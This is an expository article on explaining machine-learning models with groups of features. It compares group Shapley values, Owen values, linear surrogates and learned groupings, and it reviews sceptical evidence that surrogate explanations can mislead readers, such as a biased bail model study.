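|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.64 | −0.01 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 2.57 | 0.00 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.01 | 0.58 |

A new model trained without group 1 does just as well, because it can use the copy in group 2. Au and colleagues therefore prefer retraining when groups overlap, as long as there are few enough groups to make it practical. That is good advice for a developer deciding which data to buy. But shuffling group 1 makes the finished model's errors much larger, which shows that the model does use it, so a score of zero would be wrong for someone who wants to know what that model relies on.

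In another of their simulations, three groups of features have equal influence on the target and a fourth has none. When correlations within groups are about equally strong across the groups, every measure gives the first three equal importance. When the correlations differ, the permutation-based measures give the group with the weakest correlations, on average, less than half the importance of the group with the strongest. Au and colleagues conclude that no method recovered the true importances, but they add that the models may have learned unequal effects. The random forest, a collection of decision trees, hardly ever used the influential features of the weakly correlated group for a tree's first split. If the models did learn unequal effects, the scores are wrong about the data but may be faithful to the model, as an explanation of it should be.

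### Adding up the members' attributions

Developers often already have an attribution for every feature, so the cheapest group score is the sum:

$$\Phi_G = \sum_{j \in G} \phi_j$$

This is the group's total contribution when each member counts as a separate player. Chen, Lundberg and Lee use this rule, with a correction for genes in several groups, to explain neural networks that predict Alzheimer's disease and the stage of breast cancer tumours from gene activity. They also report a remainder for genes in no group. To validate the results, they cite earlier studies that link the top-scoring gene groups to the disease. Such agreement is reassuring about the biology but is weak evidence about the model, which could have reached accurate predictions through other genes.

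Many developers take the absolute value of each feature's attribution before adding up the attributions in a group. *Deep Multimodal Wearable Sensor Fusion for Detection of Body-Focused Repetitive Behaviors* (2026) adds the absolute SHAP values in each of six groups, such as motion and temperature readings. It also reports the average per feature, because the groups differ in size.

Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, argue for adding first and taking the absolute value afterwards. They work with additive models, which learn a separate curve $f_j$ for each feature and add up the results. Over $n$ training examples, the importance of a group is

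$$I_G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big|\sum_{j \in G} f_j(x_{tj})\Big|$$

The developer can choose the groups after training, let them overlap, and leave the model unchanged. *Group Importances*, part of the documentation for the InterpretML software package, gives an example that predicts income from census data. Five "social" features (marital status, relationship, race, gender and native country) have a group importance of 1.28, compared with 0.51 for two education features and 0.85 for age, the most important single feature. The separate importances of the five social features add up to 1.57, which is higher than the group figure because the features sometimes push a prediction in opposite directions. The group figure also leaves out terms that the model learned for pairs of features, such as marital status with working hours, so it doesn't measure the five features' full effect.

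### Treating groups as the players

Instead of adding up Shapley values for features, the developer can compute Shapley values for the groups themselves. All of a group's members are then either masked or restored together. For $m$ groups, the formula is

$$\phi_G = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{G\}} \frac{|T|!\,(m - |T| - 1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{G\}) - v(T)\big]$$

where $T$ runs over every set of other groups. As with single features, the value is an average over all orders of restoring the groups. In the earlier example of an applicant with two sufficient grounds for refusal, each group gets half the credit instead of zero.

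Treating groups as players can give different Shapley values from adding up their members' values. Take the function $3x_1x_2x_3$ with every feature at 1 and a baseline of 0, and let $A = \{x_1, x_2\}$ and $B = \{x_3\}$. The output stays at 0 until all three features are restored to 1, then rises to 3. With features as players, each feature comes last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1. The sums are 2 for $A$ and 1 for $B$. With groups as players, each group comes last in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5.

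Both answers are reasonable. $A$ should get twice as much credit as $B$ if we regard the features as three separate facts, but the same credit if we regard $A$ as one fact that happens to fill two columns. A group explanation usually implies the second view, because it presents "repayment history" as a single thing. The simplest measure gives another answer. Masking either group lowers the output by 3, so both score 3, and the scores add up to twice the actual change.

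Au and colleagues work out when the two kinds of Shapley value agree. They split $v$ into separate effects of single features, pairs, triples and so on. Both methods divide each interaction equally among the players involved, which are features in one method and groups in the other. The methods agree on pairwise interactions, because a group that contains both features gets the whole interaction, and two groups that contain one feature each get half. They disagree on a three-way interaction that involves two members of $A$ and one of $B$. $A$ gets two-thirds and $B$ one-third when features are players, but each gets half when groups are players. If the three features lie in three different groups, or all in one, the methods agree again.

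Their simulation of unequal group sizes fits this. One group had six features, two of which mattered, and the other had two, one of which mattered. The three features that mattered had equal, separate effects. The larger group's Shapley importance was about twice the smaller group's, and the values for single features added up to approximately the values for the groups.

*groupShapley* also compares the two methods by simulation. It reports a large gap between them for a model with nonlinear interactions between pairs of independent features in different groups, although this algebra implies that the gap should be zero. The simulation estimated averages from 1,000 random samples, so noise may explain some of the gap. The result is poor evidence that pairwise interactions make the methods disagree. The paper also finds that the gap grows when features in different groups are correlated. That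 is consistent with the algebra, because masking with conditional averages can then create interactions among three or more features in $v$ even when the model has none.

Conditional averages also affect faithfulness. To mask a group, *groupShapley* averages the model's predictions over inputs that share the values of the remaining groups. This avoids impossible combinations of values, but it can give credit to features the model ignores. Suppose a model uses salary and ignores job title. Learning someone's job title changes what salary to expect, and therefore what prediction to expect, so job title gets some credit even though replacing it in the actual input would change nothing. A developer who wants to know which groups the model responds to should replace the values directly and accept that some of the altered inputs will be unrealistic.

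In *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) apply group Shapley values to 10,302 car insurance records. A random forest predicts whether a customer will make a claim, and the 23 features form three groups: personal information, track record and car information. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three claims in five years, personal information lowered the predicted risk, track record raised it, and car information raised it a little.

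For a single mother of four, the personal information group raised the predicted risk the most. Jullum and colleagues find this unsurprising given her 27-mile commute and two children who drive. But they measured only the combined effect of the group's 13 features, which doesn't show which ones mattered, so the explanation in terms of her commute and children is a guess.

Grouping doesn't always make an exact calculation feasible. Jullum and colleagues started with 22,283 genes from patients with bowel disease and healthy people, and ended up with 23 groups. An exact calculation would have needed about 8.4 million combinations of groups, so they used 5,000 and accepted some error.

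### Dividing a group's value among its members

Owen values keep the groups as players but also give each member a share. The developer restores the groups in every possible order, as before, but restores the members of each group one at a time before moving on to the next group. For feature $i$ in a group of $g$ features, the Owen value is

$$\omega_i = \sum_{T}\sum_{K} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|K|!\,(g-|K|-1)!}{g!}\,\big[v(T \cup K \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup K)\big]$$

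where $T$ runs over sets of other groups and $K$ over sets of the feature's fellow members. The members' Owen values add up to the group's Shapley value. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) explains why: an Owen value is the member's own Shapley value in a smaller game, where the prize is the group's Shapley value. This suits people who need both a summary and the details behind it. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses Owen values for bank stress tests, so that the figures for individual inputs match the reported total for each block of inputs.

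In the three-feature example, the Owen values are 0.75 for $x_1$, 0.75 for $x_2$ and 1.5 for $x_3$. The three features have the same role in the formula $3x_1x_2x_3$, but $x_3$ gets twice as much as each of the others because it is alone in its group. If the developer moves $x_2$ into the group with $x_3$, the value of $x_3$ falls to 0.75, though the model and the input are the same. Naudot and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores across different groupings. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, likewise find that the usefulness of Owen values depends critically on how the developer defines the groups.

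Naudot and colleagues illustrate the choice of measure with an invented fraud detector. Three of its signals (a mismatched location, a foreign internet address and the use of a VPN, which hides a user's location) are all signs of a suspicious login. Ordinary Shapley values suit an investigator who wants to know which individual signals the model is sensitive to. Owen values suit one who regards the three signals as a single line of evidence but still wants to divide the credit among them. An investigator who needs only the three signals' total credit can use the group Shapley value.

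### Fitting a weight to each group

None of these measures is a group weight in the strict sense. To get one, the developer can fit a linear surrogate to the finished model. If $s_k(x)$ is the score of group $k$ on input $x$, the fit chooses the weights $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{n} \pi_n \Big(f(x^{(n)}) - \beta_0 - \sum_k \beta_k\, s_k(x^{(n)})\Big)^2$$

where $f(x^{(n)})$ is the model's output on the $n$-th input and $\pi_n$ sets how much that input counts. The weights show how best to imitate the model with a weighted sum of the chosen scores.

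LIME, one of the best-known explanation methods, measures groups of pixels in a finished model. As *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes it, LIME makes altered copies of an image, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the presence or absence of "superpixels", which are patches of neighbouring pixels. A patch's score is 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is hidden, so a visible patch's contribution equals its weight.

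The fit can be poor even when the weights look reasonable. In the three-feature example, the two groups give four possible inputs. The output is 3 when both groups are present and 0 otherwise. If all four inputs count equally, the best fit has a weight of 1.5 for each group and a constant of −0.75. The surrogate predicts 2.25 with both groups present, 0.75 with one and −0.75 with neither. Every prediction is off by 0.75 because a weighted sum can't express the rule that both groups have to be present. So a developer who reports the weights should also report how well the surrogate fits.

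For groups of table columns, the score usually has more than two values, such as the average of the group's columns. The weight is then the change in the surrogate's output per unit increase in the score. The developer has to choose the score before fitting anything, and a score that adds features with opposite effects can hide both.

The weights also depend on the inputs used to fit the surrogate. They describe a single decision if the developer uses small variations of one application, and the model in general if the developer uses the whole dataset. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) notes that a single set of fixed weights fails to describe the model's behaviour around particular inputs. *GLEAMS* (2024) repeatedly splits the range of possible inputs into boxes and fits a linear model in each one, so a person can look up the box for one case or combine the weights from all the boxes into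 a global figure.

*LAMP* (2025) uses a language model's own reasons as the groups. It asks the model to classify a text and list the factors behind its answer, with a weight for each. It then alters those weights slightly, sends them back, and asks for a new probability. A linear surrogate fitted to the results gives a coefficient for each factor. The coefficients show how the model responds when told that a factor matters more or less. They don't show that those factors produced the original answer, because the procedure never changes the text.

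### From one prediction to all of them

The measures differ in whether they explain one prediction or the model as a whole:

| Measure | Question it answers | Local or global |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped permutation | How much does this model's accuracy depend on the group? | Global |
| Retraining without the group | Could a new model do as well without it? | Global |
| Summed attributions | How much do the members contribute as separate players? | Local, unless averaged |
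| Group Shapley value | How much does the group contribute as a unit? | Local, unless averaged |
| Owen value | What is each member's share of the group's contribution? | Local, unless averaged |
| Linear surrogate | Which group weights best reproduce the outputs? | Either, depending on the inputs used |

Au and colleagues compute a global Shapley value without averaging local ones. They define $v(S)$ as the improvement in the model's accuracy when the groups in $S$ keep their real values instead of shuffled ones. Their Shapley values divide up the model's accuracy, whereas averaged local values divide up its outputs. The two can differ because a group can change the outputs a great deal without making the predictions more accurate.

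### Comparing models by topic

Measuring finished models makes it possible to compare two models that have nothing in common inside. Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *TopEx*, do this for language models by sorting words into topics. They first take the absolute Shapley value of each word wherever it occurs and average the results. If "tasty" has values of 0.73 and 1.29 in two restaurant reviews, its importance is 1.01. The importance of a topic $t$ is then

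$$G_t = \sum_{w \in t} P(t \mid w)\, g_w$$

where $g_w$ is the importance of word $w$ and $P(t \mid w)$ is the share of the word that belongs to the topic. The topics come either from a standard psychological dictionary or from an algorithm that finds words that tend to appear in the same texts. In the latter case, Havaldar and colleagues named each topic after looking at its top 15 to 20 words.

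Two small language models, DistilRoBERTa and GPT-2, were trained to predict the star ratings of reviews, the emotions in online comments, and the age and gender of bloggers. On five-star reviews, the word groups that differed most in importance were "dining", which was more important in DistilRoBERTa, and "negativity", which was more important in GPT-2. On comments that express fear, negative-emotion words accounted for 16.1% of the total importance in DistilRoBERTa and 7.1% in GPT-2. Both models classified fear with 99.1% accuracy, so comparing their accuracy alone would not have shown this difference.

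Havaldar and colleagues report one trained model of each type, so the differences between the types might be no larger than those between two training runs of the same type. The comparison also uses absolute values, which don't show whether a topic raised or lowered the predicted rating. The suggestion that GPT-2 recognises bad reviews by their negative words is therefore a hypothesis. Masking all the negative words and comparing how the two models' predictions change would test it.

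Havaldar and colleagues also describe a version that adds up the signed values within each text before taking absolute values. The topic scores for one text then add up to the model's output, which they say makes the explanation faithful. But this is a weaker property than faithfulness, because different scores can have the same total. In the three-feature example, scores of 2 and 1 add up to the same total as scores of 1.5 and 1.5.

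### Letting users choose the groups

*CafGa*, a tool by Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025), lets the user decide which words belong together. It deletes random combinations of these groups from a prompt, collects ten answers from the language model for each combination, and records the share that meet a condition, such as containing the word "no". A weighted linear regression then estimates a Shapley value for each group. This combines the two approaches, since a linear surrogate's weights are Shapley values when $\pi_n$ is set suitably.

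In one example, GPT-4o mini has to decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer who doesn't eat raw meat. The restaurant serves only steak tartare, which is raw. The user first treats each sentence as a group and finds that two sentences matter most, then isolates phrases such as "signature and only dish" and measures again. The new explanation gives high scores to the phrases that contain the necessary facts.

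The tool checks each explanation with the deletion and insertion tests. It plots the results against the percentage of words removed or restored, rather than the percentage of groups, so that an explanation doesn't look better simply because its groups are large. In the restaurant example, the score rose from 0.77 to 0.96 when the user switched from sentences to phrases. This supports the conclusion that the answer depends on those phrases. Boyle and colleagues go further and conclude that the model followed the correct reasoning, but a model that simply associates "raw" with refusal might also pass the test.

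Boyle and colleagues also ran a two-stage user study. Ten people, six of whom had experience with machine learning, used the tool on tasks such as judging reviews and answering questions that require several facts. On a scale from 1 to 7, the novices rated the tool higher than the experienced users did for helping them understand the language model (6.3 against 5.8), but lower for ease of use (3.0 against 5.0).

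Four other people, all with machine-learning training, then compared these explanations with the output of two automatic methods. They preferred the human-made groups 64% of the time, MExGen 28% and PartitionSHAP 8%. MExGen starts with large blocks of text and refines the most important one, while PartitionSHAP computes Owen values over a hierarchy of text segments. The preference for human-made groups was strongest, at 75%, for questions that require several facts.

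Four judges are too few for a precise estimate, and their preferences measure how plausible the explanations seem. People who group words by meaning will produce explanations that other people find sensible. The deletion and insertion tests involve the model, but Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are partly circular, because the explanations and the tests both rely on deleting text. A user who keeps regrouping until the score improves makes this worse, since some groupings will score well by luck. A fairer check would be to fix the groups first and then test them on new prompts of the same kind.

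## The case for grouping features by what they do in the model

People who group words or columns by meaning are guessing that the model treats features with similar meanings similarly. The alternative is to work out the groups from the model's behaviour and look for names afterwards. Sum-of-Parts learns its groups while training a new model, but researchers have also found ways to work out groups for a model that is already trained.

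Grouping features by meaning can separate features that the model uses together. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) explains why a model predicted high demand for bike rentals on a particular day. The Shapley values for single features are puzzling, because winter and humidity get positive values and a medium temperature gets a negative one. The paper's method groups season, humidity and temperature because the model responds to the combination of a dry day and warm weather for winter. It also groups the day of the week with wind speed, because the day is a Saturday with little wind, whereas someone sorting the columns by name would put wind speed with the other weather features.

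Features can belong together because the model uses them alike, so that one could replace the other, or because it uses them in combination, so that the effect of one depends on the other. Similarity in meaning is a poor guide to either relationship. "Loans repaid" ($R$) and "late payments" ($L$) have similar descriptions, but in the loan score $2R - 2L + S$ they have opposite effects and don't interact.

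### Neurons that help to name a state capital

The units inside a language model are unlabeled, so researchers have to find out what they do before sorting them. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight language model. One of its tasks is to answer questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Earlier researchers had traced the answer by hand and found that the model first recalls Texas, then the capital of Texas. They had also sorted the neurons by hand into named groups called supernodes.

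ADAG first draws an attribution graph, a diagram that links the input words, the neurons that mattered and the candidate next words. A neuron's attribution is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the total score of the five most likely next words. ADAG drops any neuron whose attribution is below 0.5% of that total. To compute the gradients, it treats the network's nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers, so the calculation takes little compute but is approximate.

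Each remaining neuron gets two profiles per question. The input profile lists how much each word of the question contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output profile lists how much the neuron added to or subtracted from the score of each candidate answer. ADAG compares two neurons by the cosine similarity of their input profiles, $a$, and of their output profiles, $b$. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

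$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, it is 0.18, while the ordinary mean is 0.5. If one neuron raises the score of "Austin" and the other lowers it, $b$ may be negative, and the combined similarity is then zero, even if the input profiles match closely. Arora and colleagues often saw neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects on the answer, and naming these neurons by the words that activate them would give them the same name.

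ADAG averages $s$ over all questions in which both neurons appear. Spectral clustering then treats these averages as link strengths in a network and looks for sets of neurons with strong links within each set and weak links between sets. The researchers choose the number of sets by hand.

They compared this method with several alternatives. In the table, two neurons in the same cluster count as opposite only if they push every candidate answer in opposite directions. Size imbalance is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when neurons are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

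| Method | Opposite pairs, 16 clusters | Opposite pairs, 64 clusters | Size imbalance, 16 clusters | Silhouette, 16 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, spectral clustering (chosen) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary mean, spectral clustering | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| k-means on joined profiles | 14.4% | 10.3% | 2.97 | −0.06 |
| Ward clustering on joined profiles | 14.6% | 12.4% | 3.28 | −0.08 |
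| Spectral clustering on joined profiles | 20.2% | 22.5% | 3.81 | −0.17 |

The chosen method clearly avoids mixing neurons with opposite effects, though this is partly built in, because it gives such pairs a similarity of zero. Its silhouette score of 0.07 means that the 16 clusters are barely separated. More importantly, every method in the table clusters the same input and output profiles. The table therefore shows which way of clustering by function works best, but not whether clustering by function works better than clustering by meaning. Testing that would require supernodes made from written descriptions of the neurons.

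### Naming the clusters last

After clustering, ADAG averages the profiles in each cluster and gives the result to a language model, which writes several candidate descriptions. A second language model predicts the profile from only a description and the questions. ADAG scores each description by the correlation between the predicted and actual profiles, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Another language model then shortens the descriptions to a label such as "Dallas Texas".

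This is a stricter test than most group names get. In the hotel recommender, for instance, nobody checked whether a cluster's name predicted anything. Arora and colleagues tried their test on eight hand-made groups. The language model's descriptions scored 0.77 on average for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, while a human expert's scored 0.78 and 0.65. The comparison somewhat favors the language model, because its scores are from the best of twenty attempts, picked by the same score.

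The score also applies to the full description, but a reader of the diagram sees only the short label. Cluster 14 is "Huntington state names" in one appendix list and "West North" in another, and cluster 0 is "western state capitals" in one and "Montana capitals" in the other. If both lists describe the same clustering, the labels are less stable than one would expect from the scores.

The best evidence that the clusters are real comes from switching them off. With 64 clusters, Arora and colleagues set all the activations in one cluster to zero and checked how the model answered the Dallas question. It normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, "Austin" fell to 52.7%, while "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. That fits the label if the rest of the network still produces a capital but lacks the information about which state. Without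 the "capital city first token" cluster, the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Switching off the same cluster for the matching question about California made "California" the top answer, at 87.1%, so the cluster seems to do the same job for different states. Most of the other clusters had little effect on their own.

### Features that work in combination

ADAG looks for neurons with the same role. Another line of research looks for features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Researchers have studied such interactions for decades. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, use them to form groups. Their method, Archipelago, works on any model that a developer can run on altered inputs. Write $x_i$ for a feature's actual value and $x'_i$ for its baseline value. Two features interact if

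$$f(x_i, x_j) - f(x'_i, x_j) - f(x_i, x'_j) + f(x'_i, x'_j) \neq 0$$

while the other features stay fixed. Archipelago computes this difference twice for each pair, with the other features at their actual values and then at their baselines, and averages the squares. It takes the pairs with the strongest interactions and merges any that share a feature. In $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$, the features $x_1$ and $x_3$ never interact directly, but both interact with $x_2$, so all three form one group. The group's attribution is the change in the output when its members take their actual values and everything else stays at the baseline.

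This way of forming groups has a theoretical advantage, because measures that use the same baseline disagree only when a grouping splits an interaction. Different measures gave different scores to the groups $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_3\}$ in the function $3x_1x_2x_3$. Archipelago puts all three features in one group, and every measure gives it 3. In general, if no interaction crosses a group boundary, the model behaves as a sum of separate functions, one for each group. These measures, which include masking a group, computing its Shapley value and adding up its members' Shapley values, then all give the same number.

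The difficulty is that nearly everything may interact in a large neural network, in which case merging produces a single group that explains nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore put a price on large groups. They look for the partition of the features into sets $S_1, S_2, \dots$ that minimises

$$\Big(f(x) - \sum_i v(S_i)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i \frac{|S_i|(|S_i| - 1)}{2}$$

where $v(S_i)$ is the model's output, measured from its average, when only the features in $S_i$ keep their actual values. The first term grows when the partition separates features that interact, and the second counts the pairs inside each group. A statistical test on each pair rules out most partitions in advance. The chosen sets then become the players in an ordinary Shapley calculation. The developer still has to pick $\lambda$, and a larger value gives smaller groups.

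*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) applies the merging step to neural additive models, which add up the outputs of small networks that each read a few features. Once the merged groups share no features, an algorithm can find the provably smallest set of features that suffices for the prediction.

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest successor to Archipelago for images. Its method takes regions of the image from a separate model that outlines objects. Within a region, it starts from one influential pixel and adds pixels that interact with it, up to 2,000 per group. It detects interactions from second derivatives, which show how one pixel's effect changes as another pixel changes. Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method by replacing the highest-scored pixels with values estimated from their surroundings and measuring the loss of accuracy. On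 ImageNet, H-Sets scored 0.26 to 0.38 across four classifiers, against 0.21 to 0.32 for Archipelago. On photographs of birds, it scored 0.60 to 0.65, against 0.06 to 0.55 for Archipelago.

It is less clear that the interactions produced the gain. In a test on one classifier, raising the threshold for an interaction from 0.1 to 0.8 left the score between 0.37 and 0.41. Choosing the starting pixels at random had a larger effect, lowering one bird classifier's score from 0.65 to 0.50. Dropping the object outlines lowered the score for three of the four bird classifiers by 0.04 to 0.09. Since the outlines follow objects that people recognise, this is modest evidence that human categories can improve a grouping by function.

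Tsang and colleagues tested their attributions mainly against human labels. Their scores for phrases in film reviews correlated at 0.836 with people's ratings of how positive the phrases were, which is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

### Features that could stand in for each other

*Beyond Importance Scores* (Ghorbani, Berenbaum and colleagues, 2021) counts two features as similar if they are nearly exchangeable in the model's predictions. Such features interact with the remaining features in similar ways, even if they don't interact with each other. A person's highest degree and years of education are a likely pair, since a model that has one may gain little from the other.

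The Feature Vectors method borrows an idea from word embeddings, where words that appear in similar surroundings get similar vectors. A decision tree reaches each prediction through a path of conditions, such as "over 40, married, has a degree", and Feature Vectors treats the path as a sentence. It trains many trees and limits each split to a random subset of the features, because otherwise the trees would always use the better of two similar features and never the other. It then counts how often features occur near each other on the paths and compresses the counts into a two-dimensional vector for each feature. A small angle between two vectors means the features are exchangeable, and a long vector means the feature is important.

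In a synthetic test with 20 statistically independent features, the label depended on six of them, which formed three interchangeable pairs. Feature Vectors recovered all three pairs, which correlations could not have revealed because the features were independent. Another test used 341 features from the UK Biobank health study to predict lung cancer. Feature Vectors grouped the time since a person stopped smoking with features related to age, and put measures of total exposure to tobacco in a different group. Sorting by name would surely have put both under "smoking".

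But Feature Vectors grows its own trees from the data, and Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited to tree models that choose from random subsets of features. If a bank applied the method to the data used to train a neural network, it would learn which features are exchangeable in those trees, but the network may use the features differently.

### Groups from dependence in the data

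GroupSegment-SHAP, a method for time series, is even further from the model. Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, want to explain predictions from several variables recorded over time, such as share prices or the signals from a heart monitor. They group variables that depend on each other in the training data, using a measure called HSIC:

$$\text{HSIC}(X_d, X_{d'}) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(H K_d H K_{d'})$$

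$K_d$ holds the similarity between every two of the $n$ observations of variable $d$, $H$ subtracts averages, and tr adds up the product's diagonal entries. The measure is high when times with similar values of one variable tend to have similar values of the other, even if the relation isn't a straight line. Spectral clustering uses this measure to group the variables. The method then splits each group's series wherever the distribution of values changes significantly. A player in the Shapley calculation is one group over one stretch of time, such as two moving averages of the S&P 500 share index over the last seven trading days.

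Kim and Park tested the method on motion sensors in a phone, an electricity transformer, heart recordings and the S&P 500. In a deletion test, they measured how much the model's error grew. GroupSegment-SHAP beat five other Shapley methods on all four datasets, by 9% over the best rival on the transformer data and by 61% on the S&P 500. They also kept the rest of the method fixed and changed only the grouping of variables. Higher scores are better, and the units differ between columns:

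| Grouping | Phone sensors | Transformer | Heart recordings | S&P 500 (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By dependence (HSIC) | 3.225 | 28.339 | 0.128 | 11.1 |
| By ordinary correlation | 2.714 | 24.103 | 0.119 | 8.3 |
| None | 2.053 | 22.108 | 0.110 | 7.7 |
| Random, same number of groups | 1.680 | 16.241 | 0.087 | 5.8 |

Random groups did worse than no groups on every dataset, so the choice of groups matters. But Kim and Park didn't test groups based on the variables' names. The deletion test may also favour groups of dependent variables for a reason largely unrelated to the model's internal structure. If two variables are near-copies, masking only one leaves its information in the other. A method that gives both the same score masks them together, which makes the error jump.

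In another test, Kim and Park built synthetic series so that they knew which parts determined the target. Their method's overlap with those parts averaged 0.403, against 0.324 for the best rival. They warn that this test may favour their method, because they built the answer out of groups and time segments.

HSIC is computed without the model, so two models trained on the same series would get the same groups of variables even if one of them ignored half the variables. Only the Shapley values would differ. GroupSegment-SHAP therefore supports grouping by the data's structure, which may or may not match what the model does.

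### Costs of letting the model choose

Groups that nobody chose for their meaning can be hard to name. On the S&P 500 data, trading volume was grouped with the VIX, an index of expected volatility, and the dollar index was grouped with the oil price. The day's highest price formed a group of its own, apart from the opening, lowest and closing prices. When Tsang and colleagues applied Archipelago to a model that targets online adverts, the method paired the user's device ID with the banner's position. This pairing might be useful to an engineer, but probably not to a customer who asks for an explanation.

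Even a correct interaction score doesn't determine how to name a group of features. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that a negative score can mean either that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. For example, a bad repayment history and a low salary are substitutes if either alone is enough for a refusal, but the repayment history switches off salary if the bank ignores salary whenever the history is bad. An applicant would need a different description in each case.

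The groups can also change between predictions, because Xu and colleagues search for a new partition each time. Two applicants at the same bank could therefore get explanations with different groups, which a regulator couldn't add up. Groups based on names avoid this problem because they stay the same for everyone.

In *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI*, Moradi (2025) groups table columns whose attributions move together across many cases. Moradi acknowledges that small changes to the data, the background values used for masking or the model's training seed can rearrange these groups, and warns against relying on a single attribution method.

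A method that groups features by correlating their attributions can group the features of the loan score $2R - 2L + S$ differently when only the data changes. The SHAP value of $R$ is $2(R - \bar R)$ and that of $L$ is $-2(L - \bar L)$, where the bars denote averages. If borrowers who repay their loans are seldom late, the two values rise and fall together, and the method will group $R$ with $L$. Among borrowers for whom repayment and lateness are unrelated, it will separate them. Archipelago would keep all three features apart in both populations, because none of them interact.

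Moradi's remedy is to repeat the grouping on resampled data and prefer settings that give similar groups each time. This helps remove groups that come from noise. But $R$ and $L$ would still appear together in every large sample of the first kind of borrower, even though the model only adds their separate effects.

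## The case that grouped explanations are only plausible stories

Whether a developer builds groups into a model, measures them in a finished one or works them out from its behaviour, the reader ends up with a short list of names and numbers. Sceptics object that the list would look just as good if it were wrong. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People and language models can find a readable name for almost any group of features.
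2. Readers judge an explanation by whether it reads well and fits what they already believe.
3. Unfaithful explanations therefore convince readers nearly as often as faithful ones do.
4. So the fact that an explanation is convincing is little evidence that it is faithful.

Suppose 95% of faithful explanations and 90% of unfaithful ones convince their readers. A reader who starts out giving an explanation a 50% chance of being faithful should raise that to only about 51% after finding it convincing.

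This doesn't show that any particular explanation is unfaithful, and developers can reply that they have better evidence than a reader's approval. They may have a surrogate whose predictions match the model's, SHAP values computed from the model's outputs, or a name that passed an automatic test. Much of the sceptics' case is that this evidence is weaker than it looks.

### Surrogates that must be wrong somewhere

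Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a surrogate for a black box has to be wrong some of the time. If it matched the black box in every case, it would be the same model in a readable form, and nobody would need the black box. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, so Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

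That conclusion is too strong if it is only about outputs, because a bank that has both models can run them on any applicant and see whether they agree. This test doesn't show whether they agree for the same reason, which Rudin considers the more important problem.

COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an influence even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and Rudin thinks it may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the weight on race may have come from fitting a straight line to a curve. A linear surrogate that gives weights to groups of features can go wrong in the same way, and could give "demographics" a large weight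 even if the model uses no demographic columns.

Rudin also objects to explanations that are accurate but leave out too much. For one image, the map of pixels that mattered for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show which pixels the network used but not how it used them. The explanation "Repayment history mattered most" has the same defect if it could accompany either an approval or a refusal.

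### Law students and a biased bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether a misleading explanation could make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. They recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and asked them which of 37 features a bail model should and shouldn't use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

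Lakkaraju and Bastani then used records of about 32,000 defendants to build a model that relied on race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. The model was itself a readable set of if-then rules, so they could show it to students directly. They also fitted three surrogates to the model, choosing which features each one could mention. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one surrogate, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

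| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row had about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 10% and 70% or more is too large to be due to chance. The students also knew that the explanations showed only correlations. All three surrogates had high fidelity, so reporting it would not have warned anyone.

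A small proof explains how this can happen. Suppose two features always have the same value, and the model outputs 1 when the second is at least 0. A surrogate that applies the same rule to the first feature matches the model on every input, even though the model never uses that feature. In the bail data, race and gender don't have perfect copies, but other features evidently substitute for them well enough for a surrogate to reach 98% agreement with the model.

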